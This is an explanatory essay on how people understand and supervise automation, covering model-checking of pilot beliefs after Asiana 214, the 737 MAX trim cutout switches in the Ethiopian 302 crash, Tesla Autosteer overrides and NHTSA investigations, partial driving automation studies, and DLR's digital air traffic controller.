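Two actions are enough to show the trap. Selecting flight level change puts the throttle into hold, which moves the system from state A to B, or from C to D. Disconnecting the autopilot leaves the throttle as it is, which moves the system from A to C, or from B to D. The example omits the flight directors and the few seconds flight 214 spent in thrust mode. The pilot's mental model has only one state, in which the throttle is on and the automation holds the speed.

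The computer starts with the machine in state A, where the pilot correctly understands what the automation will do. After one action, the machine is in B or C, and the pilot's understanding is still correct. After both actions, in either order, the machine is in D, where the pilot still expects the automation to hold the speed but it does not. Neither action is dangerous alone, so a tester who tried each separately would have found nothing wrong.

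The same method can show how much a pilot needs to know. If a pilot treats A and C as the same state because the throttle holds the speed in both, the pilot cannot tell whether selecting flight level change will lead to B, where the speed is safe, or to D, where it is not. Treating A and B as the same fails when the pilot disconnects the autopilot. Treating B and C as the same also fails, because selecting flight level change has no effect in B but turns C into D. The pilot must distinguish all four states to predict correctly, and so has to keep track of both modules.

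A designer could change the machine instead of asking more of the pilot. If the throttle returned to speed mode whenever the autopilot disconnected, B would lead to C and the route that flight 214 took would no longer be possible. The computer would still find the other route, in which the pilot disconnects the autopilot and then selects flight level change. If the wake-up feature also worked in hold mode, the automation would prevent a dangerous loss of speed in all four states, and the trainee's simple belief would have been close enough to the truth. That change might create other surprises, such as the levers moving forward when a pilot wanted them at idle, so the designer would need to run the check again.

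The real system is much larger, with five throttle modes, an autopilot that can be on or off and two flight director switches. These give 40 combinations, before counting the autopilot's own modes. Not all of them can occur, but there are still too many for a pilot to run through during an approach. A computer can search them easily. The FAA's 2003 design standard, *Automation*, requires designers to evaluate how new automation interacts with other functions and to test it as part of the complete system. A formal check is one way to do this thoroughly.

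The result depends on describing the operator's beliefs accurately. If designers had based that description on a complete and accurate manual, the imaginary pilot would have known about hold mode and the check would have found no disagreement. They would have needed to interview pilots, and Asiana's instructors did not all believe the same thing. Designers would also have to separate dangerous disagreements from harmless ones. In state B, for example, a pilot who thinks the throttle is holding the speed is wrong about what is holding it but safe for the moment.

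### Checking automation against a model of the driver

A newer method models what the person does rather than what the person believes. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, used it to ask how much authority a car's automation needs to be safe with a given driver. They treat each level of automation as a list of actions the system may take. At one level it might only warn the driver, while at another it might also brake.

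They began with a simulated driver built in ACT-R, a computer model of human perception, memory and decision-making. The driver followed another car along a single lane and chose how hard to accelerate or brake. A learning program fed it many sequences of gaps to the car in front, sorted into four sizes, and recorded its responses. From these, the program built a simpler model of the driver with 13 states. Each state has one response to each of the four gap sizes, which gives 52 transitions.

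Hajnorouzi and colleagues then treated driving as a game between the automation and everything it could not control, including the driver, the other car and sensor errors. A program searched for a strategy that, within the limits of the model, would keep the car safe whatever the other side did. If no such strategy exists, the designers can give the automation more actions or build a more detailed model of the driver. This is a stricter test than running many simulated trips, which could miss a rare but dangerous sequence.

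For the car-following task, the program found a strategy with three modes. The automation accepts the driver's choice when there is no hazard, prompts the driver to look again when the risk is low, and brakes when the risk is high. Under this strategy, the car behind never overtakes the one in front before reaching its destination. This is a minimal standard of safety, because overtaking on a single lane would mean driving through the other car.

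The work is an early demonstration. Hajnorouzi and colleagues tested no human drivers, and their simplified driver model always responds the same way to the same situation, which real drivers do not. They planned to improve the model by feeding any failures back to the learning program, but had not yet done so. They also report results for only one design, so the case study does not show whether a version that only gave warnings would have been safe. Part of their printed sample run is also hard to reconcile with their description. When there is no hazard, the car should accelerate exactly as the driver chooses, but in two of the three rows where the automation stays in this mode, the car's acceleration differs from the driver's choice. In one of them, the driver chose to brake and the car sped up. A delay in the simulation might explain this.

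An analyst applying this method to flight 214 would check whether the automation could keep the aircraft safe if the pilot pulled the levers to idle and did not check the speed for 24 seconds. It could not, because the wake-up feature was unavailable in hold mode. But the analyst would discover this only if the model of the pilot included that behaviour, and a model based on pilots who understood hold mode might have left it out.

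## The Boeing 737 MAX: a switch that turned off too much

On 10 March 2019, an automatic function on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, malfunctioned and began pushing the nose down. The pilots correctly cut its power within 40 seconds, but the same switches also cut power to the buttons that could have brought the nose back up. Two and a half minutes later they restored the power, the function started again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

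### Trim and MCAS

The stabiliser is the small horizontal wing at an aircraft's tail. On a 737 the whole stabiliser tilts to raise or lower the nose. The elevators, hinged to its rear edge, do the same more quickly when a pilot pulls or pushes the control column. Nobody can hold a heavy column for long, so pilots trim the aircraft, which means tilting the stabiliser until the aircraft keeps its attitude without force on the column. In a badly trimmed aircraft, a pilot has to pull or push constantly, and harder as the speed rises.

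There are three ways to trim a 737. The pilots can press thumb buttons on the control wheel, which run an electric motor. Automatic systems such as the autopilot can run the same motor. Either pilot can fold out a handle on a trim wheel beside the seat and turn it by hand, which moves the stabiliser through cables. According to former Boeing flight-controls engineer Peter Lemme's blog, Satcom Guru (2019), the trim wheel overrides the thumb buttons, and the buttons override the autopilot. Pulling the column far enough back also stops automatic nose-down trim.

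The MAX added another automatic command, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), it was meant to improve the aircraft's handling at certain speeds and angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which air meets the wing. If it is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. With the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose when this angle appeared too high. It relied on one sensor to measure the angle, although the aircraft had two. Pulling the column did not stop MCAS, because it was designed for moments when a pilot was pulling the nose up.

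MCAS could run for about nine seconds at a time. Pressing the thumb buttons interrupted it, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. If the sensor was stuck at a high reading, a pilot who made only short corrections would end up further out of trim after each round.

This happened in October 2018 on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The pilots apparently did not know that MCAS existed, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing then told airlines that the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves without the pilots' command, would also stop MCAS. In that procedure, pilots flip two cutout switches between their seats and then trim the stabiliser by hand.

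### Two switches with one function

The 737 NG, the generation before the MAX, had two cutout switches in the same place, but each had a different function. Mike Baker and Dominic Gates of The Seattle Times compared flight manual documents for both models and reported in *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* (2019) that the NG's left switch could turn off the thumb buttons, while the right one, labelled "AUTO PILOT", could turn off only the automatic commands. In an earlier Satcom Guru post, *Stabilizer Trim* (2018), Lemme also described switches that stopped runaway automatic trim while leaving the thumb buttons working. On the MAX, either switch turned off both the thumb buttons and the automatic commands.

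| Cutout switches | What still moves the stabiliser on the 737 NG | What still moves it on the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Thumb buttons, automatic systems, trim wheel | Thumb buttons, automatic systems, trim wheel |
| Left switch in cutout | Automatic systems, trim wheel | Trim wheel |
| Right switch in cutout | Thumb buttons, trim wheel | Trim wheel |
| Both in cutout | Trim wheel | Trim wheel |

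The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) supports the right-hand column in its account of the MAX's flight recorder. The recorder had no channel for the switch positions, so the investigators worked them out from other data. The recorder registers a command from the thumb buttons only when both switches are in the normal position. If the flight computer commands a movement and the stabiliser stays still, at least one switch is in cutout.

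Boeing told the newspaper that its procedure had always called for flipping both switches, and that the change made their function match the procedure. It kept two switches "for commonality of the crew interface". Lemme saw no benefit in the change.

Pilots were unlikely to learn of the change from the FAA's list of differences between the two models, which, according to Baker and Gates, mentioned only new labels on the cutout panel. The new panel still had two switches, but three of their four possible settings now had the same effect, and a pilot who always flipped both switches would never discover this.

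### Flight 302

The captain, who was flying, had 8,122 flight hours, 103 of them in the MAX. The first officer had 361 hours in total. Seconds after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left angle-of-attack sensor began giving readings as high as 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. The false readings corrupted the speed and altitude on the captain's display and set off his stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The stick shaker kept running until almost the end of the flight.

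The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and on the third try it stayed on for 32 seconds. In that time, the autopilot lowered the nose to reach a minimum speed the computer had calculated from the bad reading. Meanwhile, the crew retracted the flaps. MCAS could act once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

In the table below, a lower number means the stabiliser is pushing the nose further down. The stabiliser was at 5.6 units for take-off, and the autopilot had moved it to 4.6.

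| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser afterwards (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS runs for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain presses the thumb buttons for about two seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS starts again, and the captain interrupts it with a nine-second input | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | The crew most likely moves the switches to cutout | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, but the stabiliser does not move | 2.3 |
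| 05:41:49 | The first officer tries the trim wheel | – |
| 05:43:11 | The crew has restored electric power and makes two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS runs for about five seconds | 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recordings end | – |

The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, and they worked as Boeing had said they would. The flight recorder shows that the third MCAS command had no effect. But the stabiliser was still 2.3 units further nose-down than before MCAS first ran, and the pilots now had to compensate by pulling back on their control columns. They pulled with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg) for the next two and a half minutes. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did.

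The engines were still at take-off power. The automatic throttle would normally have reduced the power, but the flight management computer had detected that the left and right airspeeds disagreed and had stopped sending valid commands. The only sign was that the throttle's displayed mode stayed at "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". The aircraft passed its maximum speed of 340 knots at 05:41:21 and later settled between 360 and 375 knots.

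About a minute after the cutout, the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it wasn't and offered to try it manually. The cockpit microphone picked up a click that sounded like the trim wheel's handle folding out, and five seconds later the first officer said manual trim wasn't working either.

Air pressing on the stabiliser and elevators makes the trim wheel hard to turn, and the load rises with speed. A 737 handbook passage reproduced by Lemme on Satcom Guru (2019) advises pilots to adjust their speed towards the aircraft's in-trim speed while they turn the wheel. For this crew, that probably meant reducing power. A pilot can also ease the load by relaxing the pull on the column, but then the nose drops, and at the cutout the aircraft was only 1,500 feet above the level of the airfield. The Air Current's *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations*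 describes how an airline pilot's YouTube channel recreated the problem in a 737 NG simulator.

Still, the aircraft was climbing for much of this time. When the cutout ended, it was 6,200 feet above the airfield and the crew had permission to turn back. At 05:43:04 the captain said that the pitch was not enough, and then "Put them up". Next came a sound like the cutout switches returning to normal. He did not explain what he intended, but the crew immediately tried the autopilot, which did not engage, and briefly pressed the thumb buttons twice. MCAS ran again about five seconds after they released the buttons. When the recordings stopped 23 seconds later, the nose was more than 40 degrees down and the speed had reached 500 knots.

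### The dispute over the crew

The Ethiopian investigators concluded that the probable cause was MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down because of a false angle-of-attack reading. The crew had not commanded these inputs and could not recover from them (AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*).

The American and French investigators who took part in the inquiry both objected to its final report. Such public disagreement is rare, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause but argued that a crew following the procedures of the time could have recovered the aircraft.

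France's BEA, which investigates civil aviation accidents, gave more detailed criticism, much of it about the minute before MCAS first ran. When the stick shaker started, the procedure called for disengaging the autopilot and automatic throttle, but the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot and left the automatic throttle on. A message that the two airspeeds disagreed should have led the crew to another checklist, which called for setting the engines to 80%. They never mentioned the message, and the BEA thinks they probably didn't see it. It also faulted the captain for trimming too little against MCAS and for not reducing power when the speed became excessive. The BEA criticized Ethiopian Airlines as well, for distributing the new information about MCAS only through a document system that could not show whether pilots had understood it.

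The BEA's points about power and trim are hard to dismiss because they help explain why the trim wheel would not turn. A slower aircraft, or one closer to being in trim when the crew used the cutout switches, would have put less load on the wheel. In simulator sessions, other crews found it instinctive to keep pressing the thumb buttons until the column felt light. But those crews were taking part in an investigation, while the captain was dealing with a shaking column, false airspeed readings and an overwhelmed colleague with 361 hours of experience.

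The crew's mistakes do not make the design acceptable. Boeing's checklist did mention, at the bottom, that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the loads before flipping the switches. The order of these steps was critical because a pilot who cut the power first and then found the trim wheel too heavy could restore electric trim only by restoring MCAS as well.

### Whether separate switches would have saved the flight

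Lemme told Baker and Gates he had "no doubt" that the NG's switches would have saved the aircraft. With those switches, Boeing could have told pilots after the Lion Air crash to flip only the right one, which would have stopped MCAS and left the thumb buttons working.

A rough calculation supports part of his argument. The captain's two-second input moved the stabiliser by about 0.1 units per second, and his nine-second input moved it at roughly twice that rate, judging by how much MCAS movement it cancelled. At those rates, winding back the remaining 2.3 units would have taken 11 to 23 seconds, and the cutout lasted more than 150 seconds.

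But nobody can know whether the crew would have used that time as Lemme imagined. An experienced Boeing test pilot and a spokesman for the Allied Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the newspaper they knew of no procedure that called for flipping only one switch. If the crew had flipped both switches on an NG panel, as pilots had always learned to do, they would have been in the same position as in the MAX. Lemme's argument therefore works only if Boeing had also given pilots a different instruction, in addition to keeping the NG's switches.

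The captain might also have trimmed too little, as he had before the cutout, when the buttons were working. It is uncertain how well the electric motor could have moved the stabiliser at the higher speed. The stabiliser was still at 2.3 units around the time of the two brief inputs near the end, but these may have been too short to reveal much about the motor. The motor then drove the stabiliser nose-down without difficulty, but this is weak evidence that it could have moved it the other way, against the load.

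Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former commercial pilot, defended giving pilots a single simple action. He pointed out that people are bad at diagnosing faults while pulling with 80 to 100 pounds of force. With separate switches, pilots have to decide whether the fault is in an automatic command or in the motor itself. If the motor jams and keeps running, they need to cut all its power, because turning off the automatic commands won't stop it.

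A switch that turns off everything is therefore the right one for a jammed motor, and it spares the pilots a diagnosis. But the crew must be able to fly with the controls that remain, and on flight 302 the remaining control was a wheel that the first officer could not turn. When MCAS was at fault, the crew needed to turn off only the automatic command, and no setting of the MAX's switches did that. A designer could provide one switch for automatic commands and another for the motor, and tell pilots to use the second if the first does not stop the movement. Pilots would not need to identify the fault before acting, though they would lose a few seconds if the motor had jammed. With either arrangement, test pilots would have to try the remaining controls at the speeds and loads that the fault can produce.

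### Changes since the accidents

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed three faults in MCAS: it relied on a single sensor, it repeated its commands, and it could move the stabiliser too far. The revised software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. It lets MCAS activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser so that a pilot can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

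These changes make it much less likely that a crew will need to stop MCAS, but they do not separate the switches' functions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2021) listed software, wiring, sensor tests, manuals and training among the subjects of its directive on the aircraft's return to service, but not the function of the cutout switches.

Regulators also disagreed about whether pilots should be able to silence a false stick shaker. EASA's directive allowed crews to do so by pulling a circuit breaker in an overhead panel, and Canada wanted the same, according to The Columbian's *European regulator moves to clear Boeing 737 MAX for flight*. EASA also required coloured caps on the breakers so that pilots could find them. The FAA agreed that silencing false alarms would reduce pilots' workload, but saw no need to require it. AIN (2020) attributes this to the FAA's safety analysis,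 which had rated a false stick shaker as a "major" failure, in which pilots can continue to fly safely, rather than the more severe "hazardous".

The FAA later accepted further changes that Europe and Canada had demanded. AVweb's *Canada, Europe Add MAX Fixes* lists a way to shut off the stick shaker, along with protection equivalent to a third angle-of-attack sensor. In December 2022 the US Congress required the MAX to have a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. For aircraft already in service, the deadline is three years after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the longest version of the MAX.

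The stick shaker's circuit breaker is also a bundled switch. According to Aviation Week's *EASA’s MAX Return Proposal Adds Nuisance Stick-Shaker Disabling Procedure*, pulling it also removes the extra force that the aircraft adds to the control column to help a pilot recognise a stall. This combination may suit the fault better than the cutout switches did, because a bad sensor can trigger both the shaking and the extra force. The pilot then has reason to remove both, and the stick shaker on the other side can still warn of a real stall.

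## Driver assistance: cruise control and steering as separate functions

The cutout switches on the 737 MAX turned off a function that the pilots still needed. Some drivers have had the opposite problem when they turned the steering wheel, which switched off the car's automatic steering but left its automatic speed control on. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), counted 111 Tesla crashes up to August 2023 in which this appeared to have happened.

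Motorway driving mostly involves keeping a suitable speed and distance and staying in the lane. Adaptive cruise control handles speed and distance. The driver sets a speed, and the car holds it, slows down behind slower traffic and speeds up again when the road clears. Lane centring keeps the car in its lane by tracking the lane markings and making small, continuous steering corrections. Many cars let the driver use cruise control alone or add lane centring to it. Tesla calls its versions Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer, and for years it called the combination Autopilot.

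Tesla's cruise control and Autosteer allow three configurations instead of the usual four for two on/off modules, because Autosteer works only while cruise control is on. Speed also affects the steering task, since a small steering error takes a fast car out of its lane sooner than a slow one.

### What an SAE level describes

The car industry's scale comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). The table paraphrases the standard's short descriptions of the six levels, which are simpler than the full definitions.

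| Level | What the engaged feature does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest, supervises continually and intervenes when needed |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises continually and intervenes when needed |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Takes over after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions | Does not have to take over to reduce risk |
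| 5 | Drives in all conditions in which people can | Does not have to drive |

A level describes the features engaged at a given moment, so a "level 2 car" is one that can reach level 2. A Tesla with only cruise control on is at level 1. It moves to level 2 when the driver adds Autosteer, and to level 0 when the driver brakes and cancels both.

The level does not fully identify the configuration either. Level 1 covers both a car that controls its speed while the driver steers and a car that steers while the driver controls the speed. The level also reflects the role that designers expect the driver to play, whether or not the driver plays it. SAE International gives the example of someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control. That person still has the role of driver, "even while they are neglecting it".

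The driver's job changes most between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 system may do all the steering, accelerating and braking, but the driver has to keep watching and take over when necessary, even without a warning. At level 3 the driver can look away until the system gives an alert or the car obviously malfunctions. The system therefore has to detect that it is reaching its limits, early enough for a driver who has not been watching to work out what is happening and take over.

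Few manufacturers have sold such systems. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes this to cost, weak demand, slow regulation and liability, which it says falls on the manufacturer from level 3 upwards. The German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, on approved motorways, at up to 60 km/h. BMW is dropping its system from the revised 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models.

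Meanwhile, both companies are bringing out more advanced level 2 systems. United Nations rules allow these systems to offer hands-free motorway driving and start lane changes themselves, provided the car constantly monitors the driver. Drivers do less of the driving but still have to watch all of it, a job Bainbridge thought people could hardly do.

### How Autosteer could switch off alone

On Teslas with a control stalk, one pull originally engaged cruise control and two pulls engaged cruise control and Autosteer together. A recall in December 2023 added an optional setting in which a single pull engages both. The setting also determines what happens when the driver turns the wheel hard enough to override Autosteer.

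| Driver's action | Double-pull setting | Single-pull setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls the stalk once | Cruise control on | Both on |
| Pulls the stalk twice | Both on | – |
| Overrides Autosteer with the wheel | Cruise control stays on | Both off |
| Presses the brake | Both off | Both off |

In the double-pull setting, overriding Autosteer takes the car from level 2 to level 1. This suits a driver who wants to steer for a while and let the car control the speed. It is dangerous for a driver who doesn't realise that Autosteer is off, because the car continues at the same speed and the driver feels little change. The mistake resembles the one on flight 214, but a driver has less time to discover it. At 70 mph, a car pointing one degree away from the direction of its lane drifts sideways by about 55 centimetres a second. A typical American lane leaves about 90 centimetres on each side of the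 car, so it starts to cross the line in less than two seconds.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the crashes behind the recall. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They studied 446 of these in detail, using video and data from the cars, and found 55 in which the driver seemed to have overridden Autosteer unknowingly. In 43 of the 55, the car crashed less than five seconds later. The car typically ran off the road without hitting another vehicle. The investigators found 56 more such cases among the other 510 crashes, for which they relied mainly on Tesla's accounts.

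None of the 111 override crashes was fatal. In another 211 crashes, a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those 59. A car at 70 mph covers about 155 metres in five seconds. In 82% of the incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked only in the last second before impact.

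A different stalk would probably not have helped in most of these collisions, because the danger came from drivers who had stopped watching the road rather than from a function switching itself off. According to NHTSA, the drivers had still passed Tesla's attention checks, which at the time were too weak to keep them involved.

The review covered only crashes, so it cannot show how risky an override is. That would also require knowing how often drivers overrode Autosteer and drove on safely. The count does show that the problem recurred.

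### The recall and its follow-up

Tesla filed the recall after NHTSA had raised its concerns in a series of meetings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes to the cars:

- the option of engaging Autopilot with a single pull
- stricter attention checks near traffic controls when the driver uses Autopilot off the motorway
- closer monitoring just after the driver engages Autopilot
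- a one-week suspension from Autopilot after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera
- on two models, larger attention messages in a higher position on the screen

Only the single-pull option directly addressed the problem of Autosteer switching off alone. When cruise control switches off too, the car slows enough for drivers to feel it even if they aren't looking at the display. But anyone who steers around a pothole then has to engage both functions again, and an unexpected slowdown may surprise the driver behind.

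Tesla did not make the single-pull setting the default on cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. As a result, the same movement of the wheel can leave cruise control on in one car and turn it off in another. Two people who share a car may also expect different behavior from it unless each checks the setting the other left.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a query into whether the recall had worked. It had already identified 20 crashes of cars with the new software. Nine were collisions with something ahead, six involved loss of grip and five followed an Autosteer override. The agency did not report whether the drivers in those five had selected single pull, so the crashes could be evidence either that the new option failed to prevent them or that Tesla chose the wrong default.

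The agency asked Tesla to explain that choice and to report how many cars had the option turned on each week. Its testers also covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) by January 2026. This is a count of software installations, so the share of drivers who use single pull could be far lower. It is unclear whether the agency has since reached a conclusion about the remedy.

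CBT News reported that Tesla stopped including Autosteer on new cars in the United States and Canada in January 2026, though cruise control is still standard. Buyers who want lane centring have to subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for $99 a month. Existing owners keep the features they bought, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Quietly Kills Standard Autopilot*. Ro (2026), in *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles*, thought the likely reason was California's threat to suspend Tesla's licences over the name "Autopilot".

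This leaves new buyers to choose between a car that controls only its speed and one with Full Self-Driving, a paid option that also turns at junctions and drives through towns. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout.

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, put the number of complaints at 62 by December. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. But according to regulators, many drivers in accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically.

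Those complaints matter because drivers can supervise only what they can anticipate. In a separate investigation, NHTSA (2026) looked at crashes in which road conditions had impaired the cameras' view. The system either did not recognise the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash, and in each case it had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. An alert that late is useless to a driver who has not already noticed the danger. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reported that the agency moved this investigation to a more advanced stage in March 2026 and expanded it to about 3.2 million cars.

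In July 2026 the U.S. regulator closed an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little evidence of a hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### Letting the driver steer without switching off

Single pull makes a steering override more obvious, but other manufacturers have let drivers steer without switching the system off. When NHTSA's testers tried to steer a Tesla with Autosteer on, they felt resistance, and then Autosteer switched off. Other companies' level 2 systems suspended lane centring while the driver steered and resumed it automatically afterwards. The agency argued that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

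The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, uses the term cooperative steering for systems that let the driver steer within the lane without switching off. Its *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation from four manufacturers. At the time, Ford's and Nissan's systems were cooperative, while Tesla's and General Motors' were not. Owners of cars with cooperative systems were 40% to 48% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in tense driving situations. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggested that people may be less willing to intervene if they then have to reactivate the system.

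Her explanation fits Kirlik's helicopter pilots, who had little reason to use an autopilot that took too long to engage. In a car, similar effort may instead keep people from taking over. But the survey recorded what owners said they would do, and Tesla buyers may differ from Nissan buyers in more than their steering systems. Hands-free driving is a less likely explanation for the gap, since each group included one manufacturer with a hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel.

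Most owners in every group, including Tesla's, believed that their system was cooperative. A driver who believes this might nudge a Tesla's wheel, relax and expect Autosteer to keep steering. This could plausibly explain some of the override crashes, although a survey of owners in general cannot show what those drivers believed.

Cooperative steering has its own weakness because the system controls when lane centring resumes. If the lane markings disappear while lane centring is suspended, the driver may let go of the wheel and find that it has not resumed. A designer who tests only the usual case, in which lane centring resumes within a second or two, would miss this problem.

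Drivers also use a system differently as they gain experience with it. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a field study of Pilot Assist, a Volvo system that combines speed control with lane centring. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning. Once they were used to the lane centring, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The figures come from one system, so they cannot show whether the change would have been slower if the system had responded differently to the driver's steering.

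Manufacturers usually try to counter inattention with monitoring and reminders. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, another IIHS report, suggests that this does not work well. Its researchers followed volunteers over three years, during which the cars received updates to both lane centring and attention reminders.

The monitoring also has gaps. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that none of 14 systems met all its requirements. Ford's systems came closest. They alerted the driver immediately when something covered the camera or the driver's face, but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else. BMW's system detected hands off the wheel but did not react to a covered camera.

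### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, concluded from early insurance data that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes. But insurance claims do not record the type of road, as Automotive Dive explains, so HLDI could not separate motorway crashes from those on residential streets, where drivers would rarely have had the system on.

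In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) made that separation possible by adding police reports. She compared rates of rear-end and lane-departure crashes for 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs to find out whether partial automation added anything to automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention. Unlike lane centring, those systems step in only briefly, when a crash threatens.

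BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly lower crash rates than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone. The Nissans with ProPILOT Assist had fewer crashes on motorways and similar roads, but they also had fewer on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom have used the system, so it is hard to credit the system with the reduction. The people who chose the better-equipped cars may have been more careful drivers, or those cars may have had other advantages.

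David Harkey, the president of IIHS, described partial automation as "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). That comparison goes a little beyond the evidence. The study covered two manufacturers' older systems and recorded which cars had them, but not whether drivers were using them when they crashed. If drivers used them for only a small part of their mileage, even a real benefit could have been too small to detect. Newer systems may also do better or worse.

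Tesla publishes its own crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot technology, usually as miles driven per deployment of an airbag or similar device. Such comparisons can mislead because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. In a made-up example, a car crashes once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles in towns, whether or not the automation is on. If owners use the automation only on motorways and split their manual miles equally between motorways and towns, they will crash once every 4 million miles with it on and once every 1.6 million miles with it off, so the automation will look two and a half times as safe even though it makes no difference.

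Tesla's crash records are also incomplete. The company learns of crashes automatically only if the car has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and usually only if an airbag or similar device goes off. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police report.

The insurers' results are consistent with the regulator's, because a system could prevent some crashes through steady lane-keeping and cause others by letting drivers' attention lapse, with little change in the total. To test this, researchers would need separate mileage and crash figures for manual driving, cruise control alone, and cruise control with steering. In 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage with and without its level 2 system in use, but those two figures would not give the mileage for each of the three configurations.

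## A digital air traffic controller that shares the work with a human

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built a prototype digital air traffic controller, the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC), that divides work with a human controller by aircraft. DIRC takes full control of some flights while the human guides the others. Cruise control instead divides driving by task, with the car managing speed and the driver steering.

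Two people usually control a sector of Europe's upper airspace. In *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams*, Finck explains that the executive controller talks to pilots and keeps aircraft apart, while the planner arranges with neighbouring sectors how flights will enter and leave. Europe is short of controllers, so DLR wants one person to do both jobs with a machine's help.

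Engel, Jung and Wozny (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness of the “Digital Air Traffic Controller”*, describe DIRC's four functions:

- Handling a flight: DIRC accepts an aircraft into the sector, changes its height and passes it to the next sector.
- Assessing traffic: it estimates whether a flight is heading into a situation too complex for it to handle safely.
- Detecting and resolving conflicts: it looks for aircraft that will come too close and changes their paths.
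- Directing attention: it alerts the controller to events that need immediate action.

DIRC normally sends an instruction to the aircraft without waiting for approval and shows the controller what it has sent, which is roughly level 7 on the ten-level scale. If it needs help, it can propose an action and wait for approval, which is level 5. It communicates with pilots by data link, a system of text messages between the ground and the cockpit, so it can handle only aircraft with a working connection.

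### Dividing the work by flight

DIRC handles the flights it is able to manage and the human controller handles the rest, according to Böhm, Meier and colleagues in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*. Finck suggests a machine should start with aircraft in level flight that have no conflicts. The human would keep the aircraft that have conflicts and those climbing or descending through busy airspace.

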